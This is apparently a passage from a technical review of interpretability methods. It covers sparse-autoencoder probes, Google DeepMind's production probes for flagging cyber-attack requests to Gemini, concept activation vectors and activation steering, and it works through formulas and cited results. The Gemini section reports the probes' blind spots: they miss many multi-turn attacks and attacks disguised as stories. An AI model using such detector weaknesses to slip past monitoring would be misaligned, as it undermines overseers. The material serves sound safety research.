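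Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations, including ridge-penalised logistic regression. To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

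On average it did not. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful improvement at any setting. With plentiful, balanced data, the imaginary practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

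SAE probes also often generalised worse to inputs that differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. A feature can therefore have a recognisable meaning in the training data without covering the whole concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using each feature's maximum over all tokens beat plain last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets tested. When the plain probes could also pool over tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

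SAE features did help reveal what a probe had learned. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature for punctuation separated the classes well, and this led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But running the plain probe over ordinary text and looking at its highest-scoring tokens exposed the same confound. The SAE had an advantage in one case, a grammar dataset in which about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong. A single SAE feature was more accurate than the plain probe on those mislabelled sentences.

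*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested probes and SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known directions. Logistic probes scored 0.974 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. SAEs might do poorly on real models because those models may not store concepts as directions, but that can't explain the gap here. Some gap is natural, since the probes had labels for every feature and the SAEs had none. Still, the result gives someone who already has labels no reason to add an SAE between the activations and the probe.

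### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The experiments so far used short texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyber attacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some prompts were about a million tokens long, and the main difficulty was combining the scores of so many tokens into a single score.

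They compared several designs:

- A mean linear probe averages w · h over all the tokens.
- A moving-average probe uses the same weights but keeps a running average, in which the newest token counts for half, and reports its highest value.
- An attention probe learns a vector q that sets how much each token counts and a vector v that scores it. The result is the sum of exp(q · z) × (v · z) over the tokens, divided by the sum of exp(q · z).
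- A MultiMax probe learns several vectors v, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up those scores.
- A rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest.

In the last three designs, z is the output of a small two-layer network applied to the token's activations, so these designs are not linear probes.

The researchers trained all but one of the probes in the table below only on short prompts. For the long tests, they placed requests inside large amounts of computer code. The weighted error covers all their tests, including several not shown, and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

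| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
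| Rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

The mean fails because a short attack barely changes the average over a long input. If a 100-token attack scores 10 per token and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the attack raises the average from −1 to about −0.999. Even if attention weights count each attack token 150 times as much as a token of code, the attack makes up under 2% of the total weight. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but scores then tend to rise with length, which is consistent with the false alarms of the moving-average and MultiMax probes. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum was a good compromise.

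Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Running the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. When the rolling-window probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

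These results required far more than a few labels. The training set had 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks labelled by security experts. The researchers used thousands more examples to set thresholds, and trained each design from 100 random starting points to keep the best. Detection was still weak where training data were scarce or absent. The training data included only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and the rolling-window probe missed 26% of such attacks and 42% of those that a language model had disguised as stories.

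In a further test on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues obtained a median AUROC of only 0.814 from their linear probe, while the ordinary logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for probes with many more weights. Better settings may therefore somewhat improve the linear probes' results in the table, but they would not fix the dilution.

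Our person cannot train an attention probe on 20 labels, but they can use the moving average, which has no parameters to train. They would fit the probe on averaged activations as before and take the highest moving average only when scoring new answers. They should then reset the threshold using long, careful answers, or the detector will start flagging answers for being long.

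## Concept activation vectors: testing whether a model uses a concept

An accurate probe shows only that a concept can be read from the model's activations. A concept activation vector (CAV) helps check whether the model also uses the concept to produce its output. It is the same kind of vector that a linear probe learns, but instead of using it to score new inputs, researchers measure how one of the model's outputs changes when the activations move slightly along it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers and called it TCAV, for testing with CAVs.

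### Computing the score

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network and save the activations at one layer. They then fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

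Next they take images of zebras, which need no labels for stripes. The network computes a logit for "zebra", a raw score that it later converts into a probability. For each image x, they calculate

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) stands for the layer's activations and g for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. The gradient ∇g lists how fast the logit rises with each activation, so S(x) is how fast it rises along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive S(x):

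TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Take a layer with two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for the first zebra image is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Suppose the values of S for ten images are 0.4, 0.9, −0.2, 0.01, 1.3, 0.2, 0.7, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Eight are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of these values, so dividing all ten by 1,000 would leave it at 0.8. It measures how consistently the concept changes the output in one direction, but not the size of the change.

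### The significance test

Any two sets of images yield a vector, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and a new random set each time. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to one random set against another. With R vectors of each kind, the test statistic is

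t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/R + s₂²/R)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the concept's scores, and m₂ and s₂ those of the random vectors' scores. If 30 striped vectors average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random ones average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, t is about 7.3, which is far beyond chance. If the striped vectors average only 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20, t is about 1.0 and the result is not significant. But with 500 vectors of each kind, the same averages give a t of about 4.0. A tiny effect can thus pass the test if someone runs it often enough.

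The test also accounts only for chance variation in the choice of random images. Every run uses the same concept images, so if all the striped objects were photographed outdoors, every vector may partly represent "outdoors" and the result can still be highly significant.

Nicolson and colleagues add that the layer must have a non-linear step somewhere after it. Otherwise, the gradient is the same for every input, and a single vector's score can only be 0 or 1.

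### Evidence that the score tracks what a network uses

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they could estimate the right answer independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions written in the images. The captions always matched the pictures for one network and were less reliable for the others. To find out which networks relied on the captions, the researchers removed them and measured accuracy. All four networks still recognised cabs well, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score for cabs in all four. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied between networks, and the picture concept's TCAV score rose and fell with accuracy.

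They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People's answers correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TCAV needed few examples for some concepts. With 30 images per concept from a search engine, it showed that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

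The same calculation works for a language model. For the output, our person could use the logit of "high" minus the logit of "low" at the point where the model states its confidence. They could then test whether length affects stated confidence by using a vector fitted to long and short answers.

### Layers, entangled concepts and location

Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of CAVs that can make a score misleading. They built Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four shapes of varying colour, texture, size and position, to test these properties. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts determine each class.

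The first property concerns layers. Let f be the function that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later layer. A vector v₁ in the earlier layer and v₂ in the later one are consistent if

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

for the activations h of every input. A common step in networks, the ReLU, shows why this fails. It replaces negative values with zero, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0. No single v₂ matches both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency requires f to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. In a ResNet-50, even a v₂ optimised to match a "striped" v₁ left an error, though ordinary striped vectors matched each other better than random ones did.

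As a result, layers can give contradictory scores. In one Elements class, "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. The researchers measured agreement between layers as |2 × share − 1|, where share is the fraction of layers whose score was above the random baseline. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Testing a single layer can't reveal this disagreement.

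The second property is entanglement, where one vector represents several concepts. A vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if images with triangles always score higher along it than images without them. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and no other shape was, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept.

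This changed the scores for "striped triangles", a class for which colour is irrelevant. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" did too, even though the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the entangled vector caused the high score. Perfect accuracy doesn't fully establish this, because red was evidence for a triangle in that version and the network could have used it as a supplement. The score alone could not show whether the network relied on red or on triangles.

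Entanglement can also be negative. For example, the vector for red pointed partly away from the vectors for blue and green, so it represented "red, and neither blue nor green".

The third property is spatial dependence. In a convolutional network, a CAV normally has a separate weight for each filter at each position in the image. It is spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place always score higher than images with it in another. Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the length of the vector's weights at each position. Vectors fitted to red shapes on the left had large weights on the left and almost none on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often could not be distinguished from random vectors. Spatial dependence can therefore mislead someone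 who meant "stripes anywhere", but it also lets them test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

### Skin lesions and the choice of negatives

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a medical case. Yan and colleagues had earlier used CAVs at one layer of a skin-cancer classifier, with images that are not public. Nicolson and colleagues built a similar classifier by training a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They fitted vectors for clinical features that experts had labelled in another set of images, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They also labelled three possible confounds themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They fitted each concept's vector 30 times, using 70 images per concept.

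The vectors for clinical features classified held-out images with only 50–65% accuracy when the negatives were random lesion images. The researchers switched to negatives in which experts had marked the feature as absent, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. The TCAV scores looked similar with both sets of negatives. Irregular features tended to raise the melanoma logit, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

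The problem appeared when the researchers compared the vectors. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should point in different directions. But with "absent" images as negatives, opposites were often the most similar pairs. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or less with the vectors for all other concepts. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

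The researchers suspect the shared negatives, and the algebra of the difference of means supports them. Suppose that having visible vessels adds a vector p to the activations, that regularity adds r and that irregularity subtracts r. Compared with images without vessels, the two concepts have the directions

regular: p + r, irregular: p − r

Both vectors contain p, so if p is longer than r, they point in broadly the same direction and mostly represent "has visible vessels". Fitting regular examples against irregular ones would cancel p and leave 2r. Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV and used it in many of their experiments.

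Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores, because one was barely accurate and the other probably represented something else. The confounds were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80–90%, but the vector for dark borders had its largest weights at the top of the image. Flipping the concept images at random improved accuracy and made more scores significant, though the weights stayed lopsided. The evidence that dark corners affected the prediction was still weak. Rulers seemed to raise the melanoma logit at one layer and lower it at another, although the vectors were almost equally accurate at both layers.

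### How many random examples a stable vector needs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a CAV changes from one set of random examples to the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, its variance is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using ten times as many examples therefore cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models, for N between 10 and 300.

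In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs with a derivative near zero, such as the fourth zebra image above, at 0.01. A slight change in the vector can make that value negative, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.7. If the derivative approaches exactly zero as N grows, its sign keeps varying however large N gets. Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s.

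Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting 2,000 random images into several runs and averaging the results if the goal is a stable score. For a stable vector, they recommend using all the images in one difference of means, which gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computation. They cite 2025 work by Schmalwasser and colleagues that found difference of means about 46 times faster than logistic regression.

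These results are for a fixed set of concept examples. With few labels, those examples soon become the main source of error as the other group grows. If both groups have the same total variance V, the difference of their means has variance V/n + V/N, where n is the number of concept examples and N is the size of the other group. With ten concept examples, raising N from 10 to 100 lowers the variance from 0.2V to 0.11V, but raising N to 1,000 only lowers the variance to 0.101V.

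A stable vector can still point the wrong way. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured this by adding a known artefact to images, such as a timestamp on a photograph or extra brightness on an X-ray. The average change in activations gives the artefact's true direction. In a VGG-16 network, vectors from support vector machines and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression had a cosine below 0.6 with the true direction. A "signal-CAV" reached over 0.9. It is

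v = Σ (h(x) − h̄)(t − t̄)

where t is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the rest, and bars denote averages. For labels of 0 and 1, this sum works out as the difference of means multiplied by a constant. The result therefore fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means was better than logistic regression for shifting a model's output. Wenkmann and Garreau also point to pattern-based CAVs, published by Pahde and colleagues in 2025, which follow the same idea of finding the direction that best tracks how strongly a concept is present.

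### Learning what a user means by "funny"

A CAV can also help a person state what they want. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) uses CAVs for soft attributes, meaning descriptions such as "funny" or "violent" that have no agreed definition. Its recommender learns a vector u for each user and a vector h(x) for each film x from ratings alone, and predicts a rating as their dot product, u · h(x). Tags are then used to train the CAVs. For "funny", the positives are films that a user tagged as funny, and the negatives are films that the same user tagged with something else.

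People have different thresholds for calling a film funny. The researchers therefore fitted most of their vectors to pairs of films tagged by the same user, so that the film given the tag in question scores higher than the other. Comparing films within one user's tags cancels out that user's threshold. On MovieLens, a public set of 20 million ratings, the linear version ordered about 80% of held-out pairs correctly, averaged over 164 common tags, with 91% for "sci-fi" and 78% for "funny". It ordered only 51% correctly for an artificial tag that marked films from odd-numbered years, which suggests that the method finds a direction only for attributes related to people's preferences.

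Users can also mean different things by the same word. To find these senses, the method divides users into groups, fits one vector per group, moves each user to the group whose vector best orders that user's own tags, and repeats. The researchers tested this by merging the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into one tag, with each user keeping only one of the three meanings. Accuracy rose from 71% with one vector to 87% with several. Part of this gain is overfitting, since accuracy on the odd-year tag also rose, from 51% to 59%, but the gain for the merged tag was about twice as large.

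Learning the vectors required tags from many users, but a new user needs only enough tags to show which existing sense fits that user best.

When a user asks for something "more funny", the system adds a multiple α of the funny vector to the user's own vector. The predicted rating of each film becomes

(u + αv) · h(x) = u · h(x) + α (v · h(x))

so each film moves up or down the list according to how funny it is. In simulations, recommendations improved over successive requests and then levelled off. Real users might benefit less, because the simulated MovieLens users took the system's own vectors as the meaning of each tag. The linear version also assumes that everyone wants either as much or as little of an attribute as possible, which is wrong for someone who likes mildly violent films. Göpfert and colleagues deal with this by fitting vectors at hidden layers of a deeper recommender.

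### Penalising reliance on a concept

Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for a model that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases one level too high. For the mild grade, the score was high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up. After seeing the scores, the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

Dreyer and colleagues developed a way to do this during further training. They fit a CAV to the unwanted concept and add a penalty to the usual loss:

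penalty = (∇g(h(x)) · v)²

The quantity in brackets is S(x), the derivative behind the TCAV score. For the first zebra image, S(x) was 0.4, so the penalty would be 0.16. Because S(x) is squared, the penalty falls only as the output becomes less sensitive to the concept, whether the concept raises or lowers the output. The layers up to the one with the CAV must stay frozen, because otherwise v might no longer represent the concept.

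In one test, a network had learned to predict hair colour partly from collars, because many dark-haired men in its training photographs wore suits. Other tests used inserted artefacts such as timestamps. Heatmaps of what influenced the predictions showed that the penalty reduced reliance on the unwanted features more reliably than the other correction methods tested. Applying the penalty to only a single class lets the network still use the concept where it is relevant.

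The penalty only covers the fitted direction, so the alignment results matter here. If v has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept's true direction, a gradient at right angles to v incurs no penalty, but up to 80% of its length can lie along the true direction. With a cosine of 0.9, the limit is 44%. Entanglement creates the risk that the penalty covers too much, since penalizing a "red" vector that also carries "triangle" would train the network to ignore triangles too.

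## Steering vectors: changing behaviour along a concept

Penalizing a concept requires further training, which changes the network's weights. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Because the weights stay the same, removing the steering vector undoes the change.

### Contrastive activation addition

A popular recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed on Llama 2 chat models. It extends a method by Turner and colleagues that subtracted the activations for a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun illustrates CAA with a dataset about short-sighted choices:

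1. Write a question with two lettered answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. Here the choice is between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and taking the 10 dollars is short-sighted.
2. Run the model on the question twice, once with each answer's letter appended, and save the activations at that letter. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences over all n questions.
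4. While the model generates a new answer, add a multiple of this average at the same layer for every new token.

In symbols, with y⁺ for the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ for the other,

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)], then h ← h + αv

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is the same difference of means used as a probe, and the advice on confounds also applies here. For example, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that v would not simply represent "B" as opposed to "A".

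Our person could build a vector from their pairs of confident and hesitant wordings and subtract it, but this would probably make correct answers more hesitant too. One remedy is to subtract it only for answers that the overconfidence probe flags.

### Choosing the strength

The multiplier α, or steering strength, has to be large enough to change the behaviour and small enough to keep the text readable. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this trade-off with a simplified model whose activations pass straight to the output. In that model, adding αv raises the logit of each possible next token z by α · M(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. The steered probability is therefore

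p(z, α) = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(α · M(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens. A token gains probability as long as its M exceeds the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. But this average rises with α, so most tokens with the concept reach a peak and then decline. Only the token with the highest M keeps gaining.

Suppose someone steers towards hesitation, and the next word can be "is", "probably" or "perhaps", with M equal to 0, 1 and 3:

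| Strength α | "is" | "probably" | "perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% |

At a strength of 1, the model hedges about a third of the time. At 3, it writes "perhaps" almost every time, whether or not it fits the sentence. Real models have many more layers after the vector, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found support for the predicted pattern in tests on eleven language models. The peak's position depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

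The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer makes sense). The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased, but stayed low throughout, at 11–23% overall depending on the model and method. The best range differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. The best strength also depends on the method. On two of the models, a vector made from a probe's weights needed a multiplier about 20 times as large as a difference-of-means vector did.

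In practice, people find the strength by trial. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, on five questions each. A language model scored the answers for the desired trait and for coherence, both from 0 to 100. Among settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait score and then searched around it in steps of 0.1. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used a check that needs no judge. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, an average KL divergence of 0.1. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

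Such searches find a good compromise but do not remove the trade-off. In the summarisation experiments of *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), stronger steering gave more control over topic, sentiment and readability but produced worse summaries. Combining a vector with a prompt gave the best compromise.

### How many pairs a stable vector needs

Write the difference for one pair as dᵢ = s + eᵢ. Here s is the average over all the pairs of this kind that someone could write, and eᵢ is whatever else differs within the pair. The vector from n pairs is then s plus the average of n noise terms. If the noise has total variance σ², that average has an expected squared length of σ²/n. When the noise spreads over thousands of dimensions, its average lies almost at right angles to s, so by Pythagoras the squared length of v is about ‖s‖² + σ²/n. The cosine between v and s is ‖s‖/‖v‖, which gives

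cos(v, s) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n), with r = σ²/‖s‖²

For r = 20, the cosine is 0.65 at 15 pairs and 0.91 at 100.

Braun measured how steering vectors converge as the number of pairs grows, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

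Because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, the two vectors share some of their noise, and this raises the cosine. Under the same assumptions, the expected measurement is √((1 + r/500)/(1 + r/n)) instead of 1/√(1 + r/n):

| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction, r = 3 | Cosine with the true direction, r = 20 | Cosine with the 500-pair reference, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
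| 15 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The overlap matters little at 15 pairs. At 150 it is enough to lift a vector from just below 0.95 to just above it.

A person can estimate r from the pairs themselves. Let q be the average squared length of the individual differences, divided by the squared length of v. With many pairs, r is about q − 1. With few pairs, noise also lengthens v, and a better estimate is

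r ≈ (q − 1) / (1 − q/n)

In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as v for the behaviours that steered best and more than four times as long for those that steered worst, so r is about 3 for the best and above 15 for the worst. If our person's ten pairs give q = 7, then r is about 20 and the cosine is only 0.58. If q is close to n, the pairs have almost nothing in common and v is mostly noise.

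Other measurements show a similar range. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors from 5 to 30 random pairs varied too much for the researchers to compare ways of writing the prompts. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) compares language vectors estimated from 100 sentences with references estimated from 1,000. The average cosine for the worst language was about 0.96 in the Aya models but only 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B, which would correspond to an r of about 40.

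Noise also limits how strongly the vector can be applied. At a cosine of 0.65, more than half of the vector's squared length lies in irrelevant directions, so increasing α adds more noise than signal. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports results that fit this for a "vegan" persona in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones.

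### Why a stable vector can still fail

The cosine formula measures how close v is to the average difference for pairs of a given kind. That average may not represent the intended concept, and adding it may not change the behaviour reliably. Braun found that preceding each question with an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made vectors converge much faster. For most datasets, ten pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 when the activations came from the end of the prompt, before any answer. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Different kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines as low as 0.07 between them, although their average effects were similar.

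Braun computed each steering vector from 250 pairs, more than enough to make it stable, and tested it on 500 new questions per dataset. Reliability was measured by how steering changed the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average for all seven kinds of prompt, but lowered it for 29–43% of samples. In individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. A lower difference means that the desired answer became less likely relative to the other, which does not always change the model's choice.

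An average can hide such cases. If 65% of samples gain 3 and 35% lose 1, the average gain is still 1.6. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) makes the same point about vectors for tasks such as forming the past tense. Steering lowered average accuracy in at most 1% of the cases tested, but many individual examples could still have got worse.

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and v. Setting n = 1 in the cosine formula gives an expected agreement of about 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.5 for r = 3 and 0.22 for r = 20. So r, which determines how many pairs a person needs, also predicts how well the vector will work. Adding pairs improves the estimate of s but does not make the individual differences agree more with one another.

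The other predictor is how well v separates the two groups of activations:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores along v. With a strength of 1, steering moves the average negative example to the average positive one. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and d′ is 4, only about 2% of the negative examples remain on the negative side of the midpoint. If d′ is 1, about 31% do.

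Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, since they found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours (ordinary correlation, r = −0.045). However, they measured separation as a difference between averages, ignoring the spread within each group, and they scored free text, whereas Braun compared the logits of two answers. Their result is a good reason not to choose vectors by length, but it leaves open whether d′ predicts success in free text.

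Steering is unreliable partly because its effect depends on details unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. How well it worked often depended on whether "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", stood for the desired answer. The letter that worked better varied between datasets, and in some datasets these label choices explained much of the variation between inputs.

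This happened even though the training pairs were balanced. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but it doesn't ensure that later layers respond to v in the same way whichever letter is correct. Researchers should therefore report the effect separately for each letter, or for long and short answers. Steering success on the two models was strongly correlated across datasets (0.77), which suggests that a behaviour that is hard to steer in one model will often be hard to steer in another.

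### Vectors optimised on a single example

A person can also train the vector directly instead of averaging differences. They choose an input and a desired answer, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust v step by step to make that answer more likely. One example is enough to train a vector this way, but success on that example is weak evidence that the vector will work on other inputs, just as a probe's perfect fit to a few labels is weak evidence that it will work on new data.

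Some of these vectors do generalise. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) presents a method for making models that answer questions about images less likely to describe things that are not there. The researchers optimised a vector on one example and added it to the activations of all image tokens at one layer. The vector gave consistent improvements on other inputs.

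The method uses more data than "one example" suggests, however, because it first searches a large training set for an informative example, one that the model answers correctly only some of the time. An example picked at random may give a worse vector. *COLD-Steer* (2026) argues that trained steering methods in general need many labelled examples to work on new inputs. This is compatible with the one-example result if a single shift is enough to counter a general tendency, such as inventing objects, but not to produce behaviour that depends on the details of each input.

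The cosine formula does not apply to these vectors, because optimisation can produce any shift that gives the desired answer, and that shift may be far from the model's direction for the concept. If our person optimised a vector to make one overconfident answer about history more hesitant, the vector might work by promoting the word "perhaps", shortening the answer or changing the subject. They would need to test it on other topics and on correct answers before relying on it.

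### Which behaviours respond to steering

Steering works for many behaviours, but not for a sizeable minority. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

Bas and Novak argue that steering works for dispositions but fails for knowledge. On a scale of 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 91 for personality traits such as extraversion, but only 67 for personas such as pirates and 51 for public figures such as Marie Curie. A plain prompt scored about 89 for both personas and public figures, so the model could imitate these characters. Adding a constant vector apparently did not supply the facts and vocabulary that the imitation needs. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because personas peaked higher than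 personality traits in the same paper's search over steering strengths.

The task vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* also worked best where the model was already competent. Accuracy without steering correlated with steering success at 0.72–0.87 across six models.

Findings differ on how easily style can be steered. Fan and colleagues found that surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7–15%, compared with 13–30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. But Subbiah and colleagues, who tested 36 writing traits on two larger models, found that capitalising words for emphasis was among the easiest, along with bullet points and a formal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the hardest.

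Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect a whole text and match the model's usual habits. This makes sense for a method that adds the same vector at every token. A formal tone applies to every sentence, but a rhyme matters only at the end of a line and has to match an earlier one. By this reasoning, it should be easier to make a model sound hesitant throughout an answer than only about the doubtful claim.

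### Transfer to other prompts and tasks

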